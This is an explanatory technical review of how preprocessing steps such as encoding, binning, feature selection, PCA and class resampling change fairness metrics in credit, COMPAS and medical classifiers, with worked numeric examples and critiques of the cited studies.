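Biswas and Rajan found that label encoding introduced bias on German Credit and Titanic, relative to one-hot encoding. One Titanic pipeline uses passengers' surnames as a feature. The 891 passengers have 667 different surnames, so label encoding numbers them from 0 to 666 in an order that has no meaning. They suggest that putting all the surnames in one column gives the feature extra weight. The encoder was one of the stages with the largest effect on fairness, and it also improved performance.

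Surnames may carry some information, since families travelled together, but with about 1.3 passengers per surname, there is little to learn from most of them. One-hot encoding creates hundreds of columns that are almost entirely zeros, and it can't represent a surname that appears only in the test data. The measured effect is the difference between two poor ways of handling surnames, and a developer might do better to replace the feature with something like family size.

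*The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019) compared integer and one-hot encoding using decision trees and random forests, with 30 random seeds per configuration. On Adult, most differences were negligible. On German Credit, the results section reports that one-hot encoding tended to give fairer predictions, but the discussion reports the opposite, so the study doesn't establish which encoding is fairer.

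The comparison is also less informative because the integer version of Adult dropped incomplete rows, while the one-hot version kept them. Valentim and colleagues also chose tree software that supports categorical columns. If the software treated the integers as categories, the integer encoding didn't impose a false order.

### Encoding a protected attribute

*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) studies how to encode a column such as ethnicity when the classifier is allowed to use it. The paper distinguishes two sources of unfairness. Irreducible bias comes from a real difference in average outcomes between large groups, which more data won't remove. Reducible bias comes from estimating a small group's average from too few people.

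Target encoding illustrates the second. Suppose 60% of a small group repay, but the training data include only five of its members. There is a 32% chance that at most two of the five repaid, which would give the group an encoded value of 0.4 or lower. A classifier that uses only this column and a cut-off of 0.5 would then refuse the whole group, though with another training sample it might approve them all.

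Regularisation makes the encoded values less dependent on small samples. Smoothing mixes the category's average with the overall average:

encoded value = w × category average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of people in the category, and m sets the strength of the smoothing. If 70% of all borrowers repay and m is 20, a category in which one of four borrowers repaid moves from 0.25 to 0.63. A category in which 240 of 400 repaid moves only from 0.600 to 0.605. The other method adds random noise to the encoded values in the training data, but not in the test data. The column then predicts the outcome less accurately in training, so the classifier relies on it less.

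The main experiment used COMPAS data, split equally into training and test sets, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The models predicted whether the COMPAS tool rated a defendant as medium or high risk, so the positive label is the unfavourable one. Mougan and colleagues trained logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees with one-hot encoding, with target encoding at many levels of regularisation, and without the ethnicity column. For score distributions, true positive rates and average odds, they added up the absolute gaps between a reference group and every other group. Every group counts equally, so a group with less than 1% of the defendants can strongly affect the total.

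Encoding ethnicity improved AUC in every comparison with noise regularisation, but it made fairness worse, by up to a factor of ten. The stated AUC gain of 0.04 to 0.8 is probably a misprint, because a gain of 0.8 would require a starting AUC of 0.2 or lower. Target encoding without regularisation gave about the same results as one-hot encoding, and with the strongest regularisation it often matched the results of leaving ethnicity out fairly closely.

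A small amount of noise narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC. For logistic regression, the best compromise was noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Beyond that, AUC kept falling while fairness stopped improving. Overall AUC does not show how much the loss differed by group. AUC fell sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, each less than 1% of the data, but only slightly for African-American defendants, who made up 44%.

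Smoothing worked for logistic regression and the neural network but had almost no effect on boosted trees, for a reason similar to the one for scaling. It moves the encoded values closer together, but a tree can still separate two groups as long as their values differ. Noise makes the values of different groups overlap, so it affects trees too.

Mougan and colleagues found similar patterns when predicting incomes above $50,000 from California census data, though the gains in AUC were smaller. They conclude that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding, but the two performed alike until the target encoding was regularised, which suggests a narrower conclusion. Fairness seems to depend on how heavily the classifier can rely on the protected attribute. A stronger penalty on one-hot columns might have a similar effect to regularising the target encoding.

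They also combined ethnicity and marital status into one attribute with 46 categories. The largest gap in true positive rate was 0.015 across ethnic groups, 0.08 across marital groups and 0.16 across the combined groups. They take this as evidence that building combined features worsens discrimination, but the figures come from models that didn't receive the protected attributes, so the encoding can't have caused the increase. The largest gap tends to be bigger among 46 groups, some of them tiny, than among a few. In models that did receive the combined attribute, both encodings widened the gap further, and regularising the target encoding reduced it.

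### Binning and the position of the boundary

If the bank bins ages into bands that include 15 to 24 and 25 to 34, applicants aged 24 and 25 fall into different bands, while applicants aged 25 and 34 have the same age value. A tree can no longer split at age 30, so binning, unlike scaling, limits trees as well.

The position of a bin boundary can affect one group more than another. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 16 people sorted by income, eight in a "red" group and eight in a "blue" group. Ordinary equal-size binning puts four people in each bin. The paper's alternative moves the first boundary from the fourth person to the sixth, so that every bin is half red and half blue.

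| Income bin | Equal-size bins | Adjusted bins |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 red, 1 blue | 3 red, 3 blue |
| Second | 1 red, 3 blue | 1 red, 1 blue |
| Third | 2 red, 2 blue | 2 red, 2 blue |
| Highest | 2 red, 2 blue | 2 red, 2 blue |

Suppose a lender refuses everyone in the lowest bin. With equal-size bins, it approves five of the eight red applicants and seven of the eight blue ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. With the adjusted bins, it approves five of each, which closes the gap by refusing two more blue applicants without approving any more red ones.

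Adjusting the bins in this way is a bias-reduction method, while equal-size binning is an ordinary preprocessing step. Asudeh and colleagues report that biased bins led to measurable disparities in models trained on them. They stress that balanced bins don't guarantee fair predictions, since the classifier can still use other columns. Sometimes no set of balanced bins exists, so they developed a version of the method that allows small imbalances.

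In one of Biswas and Rajan's Adult pipelines, a custom stage binned age and merged detailed levels of education into broad categories such as "Dropout", "HighGrad" and "Masters". They report that both changes caused unfairness. Merging can hide relevant differences, since someone who left school after tenth grade and someone who only attended preschool might both be labeled "Dropout". But they measured the stage as a whole, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The custom feature stages in two other Adult pipelines had little effect on fairness.

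Simson and colleagues tested binning more systematically. They left age and income as they were, cut them into bins of fixed width, or divided them into three or four equally sized groups. Four of the ten most important effects on fairness were combinations of income binning with other choices, such as the classifier or the cut-off. Each combination explained between 0.5% and 0.7% of the variation. Neither age binning nor the choice between one-hot and integer encoding, which they tested only on columns with a natural order, was in the top ten.

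A small share of the variation can still matter, because the equalized odds difference in these pipelines ranged from 0 to 1. If its standard deviation were 0.25, an effect explaining 0.7% of the variance would typically move the metric by about two percentage points.

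## What happens when columns are removed, combined or created?

Keeping only the few most predictive columns often widens the gap between groups, though usually not by much. Deleting a protected attribute, such as sex or race, tends to narrow the gap without closing it, but sometimes widens it. Principal component analysis (PCA), which combines columns, can lose far more information about one group than another, but that doesn't necessarily make the predictions less fair.

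### Selecting columns by score

Three selectors in scikit-learn score each column separately by how closely it is related to the outcome. SelectKBest keeps the k highest-scoring columns, and SelectPercentile keeps the top 10% unless the developer sets another share. SelectFpr keeps every column with a p-value below a threshold, 5% by default. The p-value is the probability that an unrelated column would score at least as high by chance. "Fpr" stands for false positive rate, which here refers to unrelated columns that pass the test, not to unqualified applicants who get loans.

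SelectFpr therefore does not keep a fixed number or share of columns. In a table with about 49,000 rows, such as Adult, a column passes if its correlation with the outcome is at least about 0.01, but with 300 rows the correlation must be at least about 0.11. SelectPercentile would keep one column in ten from either table, however useful the rest were.

A strict limit on the number of columns kept can make decisions depend mostly on a proxy, a column that partly reveals which group a person belongs to. Suppose a bank's two best columns are housing and credit history. Half of the privileged group and 70% of the unprivileged group rent, and half of the renters in each group have a good history. With both columns, the bank approves all owners and the renters with a good history, which is 75% of the privileged group and 65% of the unprivileged group. If SelectKBest keeps only housing, the bank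 refuses all renters, so the approval rates fall to 50% and 30% and SPD doubles from −0.10 to −0.20.

Selection can also discard a column that predicts well only for the smaller group. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* gives an example about finding bright students. Majoring in finance is informative in the population overall but not in the minority group, while majoring in maths is informative only in the minority group. A classifier that picks only finance students is unfair to the minority.

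To put numbers on this, take 900 privileged and 100 unprivileged borrowers, and suppose half of each group repaid.

| Share who have | Privileged, repaid | Privileged, defaulted | Unprivileged, repaid | Unprivileged, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salary account | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| A clean rent record | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Across all 1,000 people, repayment has a correlation of 0.54 with the salary account and only 0.08 with the rent record, because the privileged group dominates the calculation. SelectKBest with k = 1 therefore keeps the salary account. If the bank approves everyone with a salary account, the true positive rate is 0.80 for the privileged group and 0.50 for the unprivileged group, so EOD is −0.30. SPD is 0 because half of each group gets a loan.

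SelectFpr would also keep the rent record, since its p-value is about 0.01. But the rent record doesn't help without the group column, which shows whose rent record to rely on. The group column has no correlation with repayment, because half of each group repaid. All three selectors score columns one at a time, so they can miss a column that is useful only in combination with another.

### What comparisons of the selectors found

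Biswas and Rajan also tested these three selectors in their 2021 experiment with single stages. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile often affected fairness on German Credit, Adult and Bank Marketing, while SelectFpr had little or no effect. Overall, only resampling methods had a larger impact than feature selection. These effects don't always widen the gap between groups. In the German Credit pipeline, for example, SelectKBest shifted SPD in women's favour.

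Biswas and Rajan attribute SelectFpr's good result to less aggressive pruning. This is plausible, although they say it removes columns that fall below the threshold, when it actually keeps them. But if SelectFpr removed almost no columns, its result mainly shows that predictions change little when the table changes little. A better test would make all three selectors keep the same number of columns.

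In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the same selectors on six datasets. They let SelectKBest discard at most half of the columns and left the other two selectors at their default settings. The table shows the change in the absolute EOD, so a positive number means a wider gap.

| Dataset | SelectKBest | SelectPercentile | SelectFpr |
|---|---|---|---|
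| Adult | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| COMPAS | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Bank Marketing | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Law School | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Student | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart Disease | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |

The pattern broadly agrees with the 2021 comparison, but the effects are small and the reporting has problems. Monjezi and colleagues' printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of only its qualified members. If their code does the same, the gap partly reflects how many people in each group qualify. The accuracy changes are also suspicious. Across the selectors and a fourth test, which deleted the protected attribute, EOD changed in 18 cases, and in 13 of them accuracy reportedly changed by exactly the same amount as EOD.

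Monjezi and colleagues argue that testing on one dataset makes a practice look more reliable than it is. They inferred causal graphs, which show how columns influence one another, and used them to generate similar artificial datasets. For Adult, they couldn't determine from the data the direction of the link between sex and occupation, so they tried both. In data from one graph, dropping weekly hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15. In data from the other, dropping any set of columns they tested narrowed it, by up to 0.13. Their software searched for contradictory cases, so these effects are possible but not necessarily typical.

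### Do more columns make predictions fairer?

*"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (Zhang and Harman, 2021) found that extending the set of columns improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. The 38% is a relative change, such as a gap shrinking from 0.10 to about 0.06. Adding training rows did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when there were too few columns.

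The rent records example suggests why. If the bank used only the salary account, it could collect a million more rows and EOD would still be −0.30, because the missing information is in another column.

But it also matters which columns are added. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removed single columns from models of American mortgage data, and fairness improved or worsened depending on the column. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026), software searched automatically for good pipelines. When fairness was one of its goals, it more often chose pipelines that selected rows, particularly ones that selected both rows and columns. Since the rows changed too, we can't attribute any gain in fairness to the columns.

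These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and Harman. Selecting columns only for predictive strength may drop those that help a small group, while a search that also measures the gap between groups can look for a subset that narrows it. The investigators of Upstart's lending model used the second method. According to Black and colleagues, it remains unclear whether the model the investigators found performed well enough to count legally as an alternative.

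### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest way to try to make a model fair is to delete the protected column, which is called "unawareness". *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this approach naive and warns that group fairness can easily remain poor. The usual reason is that other columns are proxies for the protected one. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) uses "feature bias" to describe cases where columns strongly correlated with sensitive attributes cause unfairness.

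Suppose 80 of 100 privileged applicants and 20 of 100 unprivileged applicants live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. The bank knows only each applicant's group and district, and it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. The table gives SPD for two scenarios.

| | 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners repay, in both groups | 70% of the privileged and 40% of the unprivileged group repay, in both districts |
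|---|---|---|
| With the group column | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Without the group column | −0.60 | −0.60 |

In the first world, deleting the group column changes nothing, because the bank approves the north and refuses the south with or without it. In the second, the bank approves the whole privileged group and nobody else when it has the column. Without the column, it decides by district, approving the north and refusing the south, because 64% of northerners and 46% of southerners repay. The approval gap between the groups narrows but remains large, and the bank now refuses 20 privileged southerners who are as likely to repay as the northerners it approves.

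The second world also shows why deleting a column differs from shuffling it. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a column's contribution to unfairness by shuffling its values among people and comparing the model's fairness before and after. Shuffling the group column would bring SPD from −1.00 to about 0, because the trained model ignores district. Retraining without the column brings it only to −0.60, because the new model learns to use district instead. A developer who wants to know the effect of deleting a column therefore has to retrain the model without it.

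Deleting the group column can also widen a gap when another column means different things for different groups. In the example with the rent records, a decision tree that uses all three columns can classify privileged borrowers by their salary accounts and unprivileged ones by their rent records. The true positive rates are then 0.80 and 0.90, for an EOD of +0.10. Without the group column, the best rule is to approve everyone with a salary account, and EOD is −0.30. The law may still forbid a lender to use the group column.

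When Monjezi and colleagues deleted the protected attribute from their six datasets, the gap narrowed in five, by between 0.02 and 0.09. It widened by 0.05 in Heart Disease, where the attribute was sex. The positive label in that dataset is "disease", so the gap concerns how reliably the model detects illness in each sex. The increase might be a real effect, since the same symptom can mean different things in women and men, but it could also be chance because the dataset has only 297 patients.

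They also report that deleting the sex column narrowed the gap by 0.13 in one artificial version of Adult and widened it by 0.09 in another. However, their results table shows the gap narrowing in both versions for logistic regression, so this example is doubtful.

### How PCA combines columns

PCA calculates its new columns, called components, without using the outcome or group membership.

1. Apply standard scaling, or at least subtract each column's average.
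2. Find the direction in which people differ most, meaning the weighted combination of columns with the largest variance. This is the first component.
3. Find the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and repeat until there are enough components.
4. Replace each person's row with their positions along these directions.

The directions PCA keeps are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the columns' covariance matrix. If W holds those directions as its columns and x is a person's centred row, the new row is xW and the best reconstruction of x is xWWᵀ. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and xWWᵀ. PCA minimizes the average error over everyone, so larger groups have more influence on which directions it keeps.

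Take 1,000 people described by two columns, x and y, that both average zero in each group. The 900 people in the larger group differ only in x, with a variance of 1, and all have y = 0. The 100 people in the smaller group differ only in y, with a variance of 4, and all have x = 0. The overall variances are

x: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

y: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

The two columns are uncorrelated, so the first component is x. If the developer keeps only this component, it preserves all the differences among members of the larger group. But all 100 members of the smaller group now have the value 0, even though they originally differed more from one another than members of the larger group did.

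Making the groups the same size wouldn't solve the problem. With 500 people in each, the variances would be 0.5 for x and 2 for y, so PCA would keep y and erase the differences within the group whose members differ only in x. Standard scaling wouldn't solve it either, because both columns would then have a variance of 1 and PCA would have no basis for choosing a direction.

### Fair PCA

In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied PCA to photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixels, and found a higher average reconstruction error for women than for men. With 20 components, the difference was up to about 10% of the total error. It persisted when they sampled women and men equally. On credit card data with 21 columns, the error was higher for less educated people than for more educated people.

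Some groups are harder to summarise than others, so a group can have a higher PCA error even with the components that suit it best. Samadi and colleagues therefore defined a group's loss as its error under the shared components minus its error under the best components for that group alone. Their fair PCA minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses, and they proved that these losses are equal at the optimum.

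In the invented example, a component fitted to either group alone would keep all of that group's information, so each group's loss equals its error. Fair PCA picks a direction about 63° from x, and both groups lose 0.8. That is 80% of the larger group's variance but 20% of the smaller group's, so whether the result is fair depends on whether loss is measured in absolute terms or as a share of each group's variance. The average error over everyone also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8.

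Samadi and colleagues' algorithm avoids some of the computational difficulty by allowing one extra component. On the face data, it reduced the loss for women and increased it for men. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the average error and the loss for the worst-off group, and proves that under certain conditions the solution is ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights.

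### Does a poor reconstruction lead to unfair predictions?

Reconstruction error measures how much of the table is lost, not whether what remains predicts the outcome. Samadi and colleagues designed their method without a particular prediction task in mind. In the invented case, if y is unrelated to repayment, the smaller group loses no information that a bank needs.

If y determines who repays in the smaller group, losing it in PCA matters, but that loss doesn't determine which group will have the higher true positive rate. All 100 members have the same value after PCA, so they get the same prediction. The bank approves either all of them or none of them, giving a true positive rate of 1 or 0. Reconstructing both groups equally well doesn't guarantee fairness either, since PCA can perfectly preserve a proxy for group membership.

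The 2021 pipeline experiments show that PCA can change a gap between groups, but they didn't test whether unequal reconstruction is the reason. PCA shifted most metrics against the unprivileged group in one Adult pipeline. In another, it was among the stages that reduced performance most, and it had one of the larger effects on fairness.

The German Credit pipeline with PCA and SelectKBest is harder to interpret. Biswas and Rajan say PCA alone did not cause the change in SPD, but the effect they report for SelectKBest explains only about a fifth of that change. Their code runs the two stages side by side and gives the random forest two principal components plus six selected columns, so removing SelectKBest leaves the forest with only the two components. The pipeline lists no scaler, so the loan amount probably dominates the first component.

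### Creating new columns

Developers also create columns by extracting or combining information from existing ones. One of Biswas and Rajan's Titanic pipelines takes each passenger's title, such as Mr, Mrs or Dr, from the name column. The title is meant to capture social status, and adding it improved the predictions. It also created a gap between women and men that was one of the largest effects of any stage in the study.

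"Mr" and "Mrs" reveal sex almost perfectly, so deleting the sex column would achieve little if the table includes titles. Titles can affect predictions even if the sex column stays. A random forest considers only some of the columns at each split, so a second column that reveals sex makes that information available more often. The title may also add information, such as whether a woman was married.

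Some of the gap reflects actual survival rates, since about three quarters of the women in the Titanic dataset survived and only about a fifth of the men. Even a perfect classifier would have a large SPD. But a lender that took titles from applicants' names would be using sex and marital status to decide who gets credit.

A created column can also carry less information about the group than the columns it comes from. BIFOLD's *in search for algorithmic fairness* describes a 2021 study by Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan, who extracted unbiased information from biased columns using transformations that people can understand. Suppose privileged applicants typically earn 50,000 and save 5,000 a year, while unprivileged applicants earn 30,000 and save 3,000. The amount saved is a proxy for group membership, but the share of income saved is 10% in both groups. If careful saving predicts repayment,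 the share may be the better column. The bank would have to replace income and savings with it, because a classifier that still has those columns can use them as proxies.

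## What does balancing the classes do to group differences?

Balancing the classes works much like moving the cut-off for a favourable prediction. It can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on which group has more people scoring between the old and new cut-offs. Balancing the labels within each group separately in effect gives each group its own cut-off, which usually narrows the gap.

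### Copying, deleting and inventing rows

German Credit has 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones. Random oversampling copies randomly chosen bad borrowers until there are 700. Random undersampling deletes 400 good borrowers at random, which leaves 600 rows. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates 400 artificial bad borrowers.

To create a row, SMOTE takes a row from the smaller class, randomly picks one of its five nearest neighbours in that class, and puts the new row somewhere on the line between the two:

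new row = row + λ × (neighbour − row), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one defaulter is 30 and borrowed 2,000 marks, the neighbour is 40 and borrowed 4,000, and λ is 0.3, the artificial defaulter is 33 and borrowed 2,600.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) sampled 289 applications of resampling and found that 47% concerned decisions about people, such as patients or borrowers. Of the 110 papers they examined in full, 46 reported results on resampled test data. Fairness metrics from such data don't describe real applicants, because resampling changes the mix of good and bad risks in the test set.

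### Why balancing acts like a new cut-off

Suppose a model is calibrated, so that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 are qualified. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds of being qualified are the product of two ratios:

odds = (frequency of such people among the qualified / their frequency among the unqualified) × (number qualified / number unqualified)

Random oversampling and undersampling leave the first ratio alone, apart from chance, and multiply the second by some factor r. A model trained on the balanced table therefore multiplies everyone's odds by r, which adds ln r to their log-odds. If p is the original score, the new score reaches 0.5 when

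r × p/(1 − p) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/(1 + r)

A cut-off of 0.5 after balancing is thus equivalent to a cut-off of 1/(1 + r) before it. If a share π of the training rows is favourable, balancing requires r = (1 − π)/π, and the equivalent cut-off is π. When 30% of the rows are favourable, balancing lowers the equivalent cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, so more people are approved. In German Credit, where 70% are favourable, it rises to 0.7 and fewer people are approved.

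To see the effect on groups, suppose 30% of past applicants were qualified and the original scores look like this:

| Original score | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 30% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Below 0.3 | 50% | 55% |

Before balancing, the bank approves 30% of the privileged group and 10% of the unprivileged group, so SPD is −0.20. After balancing, it also approves everyone in the middle row, so the approval rates become 50% and 45%, and SPD rises by 0.15 to −0.05. If the two figures in the middle row were swapped, SPD would fall by 0.15 to −0.35.

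The narrower gap has a cost. If scores in the middle row average 0.4, then 60% of the newly approved people are unqualified.

### Limits of the derivation

The derivation assumes that the model is calibrated on whatever table it is trained on, which isn't true of every classifier. For example, a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour gives the same predictions after random oversampling, because a copied row has the same position and label as the original.

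SMOTE also breaks the assumption that balancing leaves the first ratio unchanged, because it adds artificial rows where there may have been no real people. The formula in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) has an extra term for this change. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested whether the simple formula could undo SMOTE's effect on gradient-boosted trees across five datasets. The correction raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while recalibrating the model on held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

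Liu's results also show how much the method of balancing matters. The table gives the calibration error, averaged over random forests and boosted trees.

| | No resampling | SMOTE | Random oversampling | Random undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.181 |
| Adult | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.123 |

If all three methods shifted the log-odds by ln r, they should all have distorted the probabilities about as much as undersampling did. But SMOTE barely changed the calibration error, so the derivation is probably a poor guide to what SMOTE does to tree ensembles. Undersampling can also leave too little data. One of Liu's datasets had only 34 rows in the smaller class, and undersampling left about 50 rows for training.

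### What happens when only the labels are balanced

In Adult, 24% of people have the favourable label, high income, so balancing should move the cut-off to about 0.24. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies tried four balancing methods on this dataset with logistic regression in *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021). The absolute SPD between women and men rose from 0.21 to between 0.33 and 0.37.

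The reason may be that balancing the classes widens the gap between men and women in the training labels. Based on the published proportions, about 31% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. Balancing multiplies the odds of a high income in both groups by 76/24, which raises these rates to 59% and 26% and widens the gap from 21 to 33 points. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that SMOTE worsens the imbalance between the sexes, but with random oversampling women remain 14% of the high earners. The gap still grows because multiplying the odds by the same factor adds more percentage points to a rate of 31% than to one of 10%.

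They conclude that all four methods damage fairness, although their AOD figures improved for three of the four. Those AOD figures are doubtful. After undersampling, they reported an absolute EOD of 0.36 and an absolute AOD of 0.09. If women had the lower true positive rate, their false positive rate would have to be at least 18 percentage points higher than men's, which is inconsistent with women getting far fewer favourable predictions overall.

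The effect of SMOTE depended heavily on the classifier. These are the absolute SPDs for sex in Adult:

| Classifier | No balancing | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.42 |

SMOTE raised the false positive rate from 0.07 to 0.25 for logistic regression, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 for the random forest. The forest's effective cut-off had hardly moved, which is consistent with Liu's results for tree ensembles.

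Sampling also had large effects in Biswas and Rajan's 2021 tests of single stages. Its effects were the largest of any transformer they tested, and it increased bias in three of the four datasets. They used SMOTE, an undersampler called AllKNN, and a combination of the two. AllKNN deletes rows from the larger class that have neighbours in the smaller one, rather than deleting rows at random, so it changes the data most where the classes overlap, and the derivation doesn't apply.

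Their account of the individual classifiers is inconsistent. On German Credit, they report that decision trees were the most unfair with both oversampling and undersampling, favouring men. Elsewhere they name XGBoost and nearest neighbours as the most biased after undersampling, and say that German Credit pipelines generally favoured the unprivileged group. The size of the effects seems more reliable than their direction. COMPAS showed the least bias of the four datasets across all transformers. For sampling, this is unsurprising, because nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so the classes needed little balancing.

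Medical studies have mostly found less harm. Intharah and colleagues found five that compared group disparities with and without oversampling, of which four found no harm and one had mixed results. Oversampling can leave the gap between groups about the same if it moves everyone's cut-off in the same direction. In *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*, for example, oversampling reduced the true positive rate by 2.73% and raised the true negative rate by 6.20%, and both rates changed in the same direction in almost every subpopulation.

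*Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma* reported its smallest disparities with resampling. The model combined two logistic regressions, one trained with a variant of SMOTE and the other with an undersampler similar to AllKNN. Combining models can itself change the disparities, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

### Balancing groups and labels together

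Reweighing, an older bias-reduction method by Kamiran and Calders, gives each training row a weight so that group and label become statistically independent. The weight is

(share of rows in the group × share of rows with the label) / share of rows with both

Of the 200 invented applicants in the first section, 50 of the 100 privileged and 40 of the 100 unprivileged are qualified, or 45% overall. Each qualified unprivileged applicant gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45/0.20 = 1.125, and each qualified privileged applicant gets 0.5 × 0.45/0.25 = 0.9. After weighting, 45% of each group counts as qualified.

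Chakraborty and colleagues' Fair-SMOTE creates artificial rows until all four combinations of group and label are equally common, so half of each group is labeled qualified.

The derivation works for each group separately, with r as the group's new odds divided by its old odds. For a calibrated model that has the group column, and ignoring the distortion from artificial rows, a cut-off of 0.5 after balancing is equivalent to these original cut-offs:

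| What is balanced | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Group sizes only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group and label, by reweighing | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Group and label, as in Fair-SMOTE | 0.50 | 0.40 |

This explains much of the disagreement between studies that all call their method "balancing". Only the methods in the last two rows treat the groups differently, and both favour the group with fewer qualified people.

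In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, Fair-SMOTE reduced the absolute SPD for sex in Adult to 0.03 with logistic regression, 0.10 with a random forest and 0.08 with a support vector machine. They say that it doesn't compromise performance, which is true of recall and F1 on Adult, but the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 0.83 to 0.73. On German Credit, where 70% of the labels are favourable, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.64, which is below the 0.70 from approving everyone, and its true positive rate fell from 0.94 to 0.62. A stricter cut-off would also lower both measures on such a dataset.

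Balancing may not be the only reason the gaps narrowed. Fair-SMOTE also deletes a training row if a model's prediction for it changes when the person's group is flipped. Before balancing, 11% of the rows in Adult failed this test for sex.

Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared several balancing targets on Adult, German Credit and two other datasets. Fairness was best when they added artificial rows only to the smaller group, until it had the same ratio of labels as the larger one. Making all four combinations of group and label equally common required many more artificial rows, which Panagiotou and colleagues suggest may have made the data less realistic. Their classifier didn't have the sex column, so it could treat women and men differently only through proxies.

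Balancing the data by both label and protected attribute doesn't always remove unfairness. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) used a version of SMOTE for mixed data to balance every combination of the two in a dataset of university students. The paper concludes that oversampling alone didn't overcome the unfairness and that this would take more advanced methods. It adds that balancing can't make up for the information lost by merging several outcomes into two.

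### Who pays for a narrower gap?

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighing on 3,000 sets of simulated patients. A positive prediction was the favourable one because it meant identifying someone with a medical condition. In one scenario, a minority group made up a fifth of the patients, and 13.5% of them had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority.

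With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the model also missed more of the minority's cases (36.8%, up from 30.7%), which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups' false negative rates, and the rest came from finding more cases in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the additional missed cases.

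The minority lost more because reweighing pulls each group towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. Reweighing reduced the log-odds of the group with the higher case rate by 0.26 when it was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority. This group's false negative rate rose with all six classifiers tested. With a decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates were almost equal before reweighing and 4.3 points apart afterwards.

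The simulated labels were correct, which affects the conclusion. If doctors miss many cases in a minority group, the records will undercount that group's cases. Reweighing would then raise the group's scores, which Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge may correct a bias in the records.

A developer could also set the cut-offs directly. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) used a separate cut-off for each group on two financial datasets. It reported better balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) than with oversampling, both overall and for the worst-off group. Separate cut-offs make the different treatment of groups explicit, so it is easier to audit but may be harder to defend legally, as in the Upstart case.

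### Balancing only the sizes of the groups

Equalising group sizes shouldn't change a calibrated model that has the group column and can learn a separate rule for each group. It can matter a lot when the model has to use the same rule for every group.

The example with salary accounts and rent records from the previous section shows this. With 900 privileged and 100 unprivileged borrowers, SelectKBest kept the salary account, and EOD was −0.30. If the bank duplicates unprivileged borrowers in the data until there are 900, the correlation with repayment becomes 0.30 for the salary account and 0.40 for the rent record, so SelectKBest keeps the rent record instead. The true positive rate is then 0.50 for the privileged group and 0.90 for the unprivileged group. This makes EOD +0.40, a larger gap than before, and it now favors the unprivileged group.

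In simulations for *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) similarly found that upweighting, oversampling and SMOTE all improved AUC for the smaller group when the columns predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. If the columns predicted it the same way in both, adding weight or rows to the smaller group only added noise.

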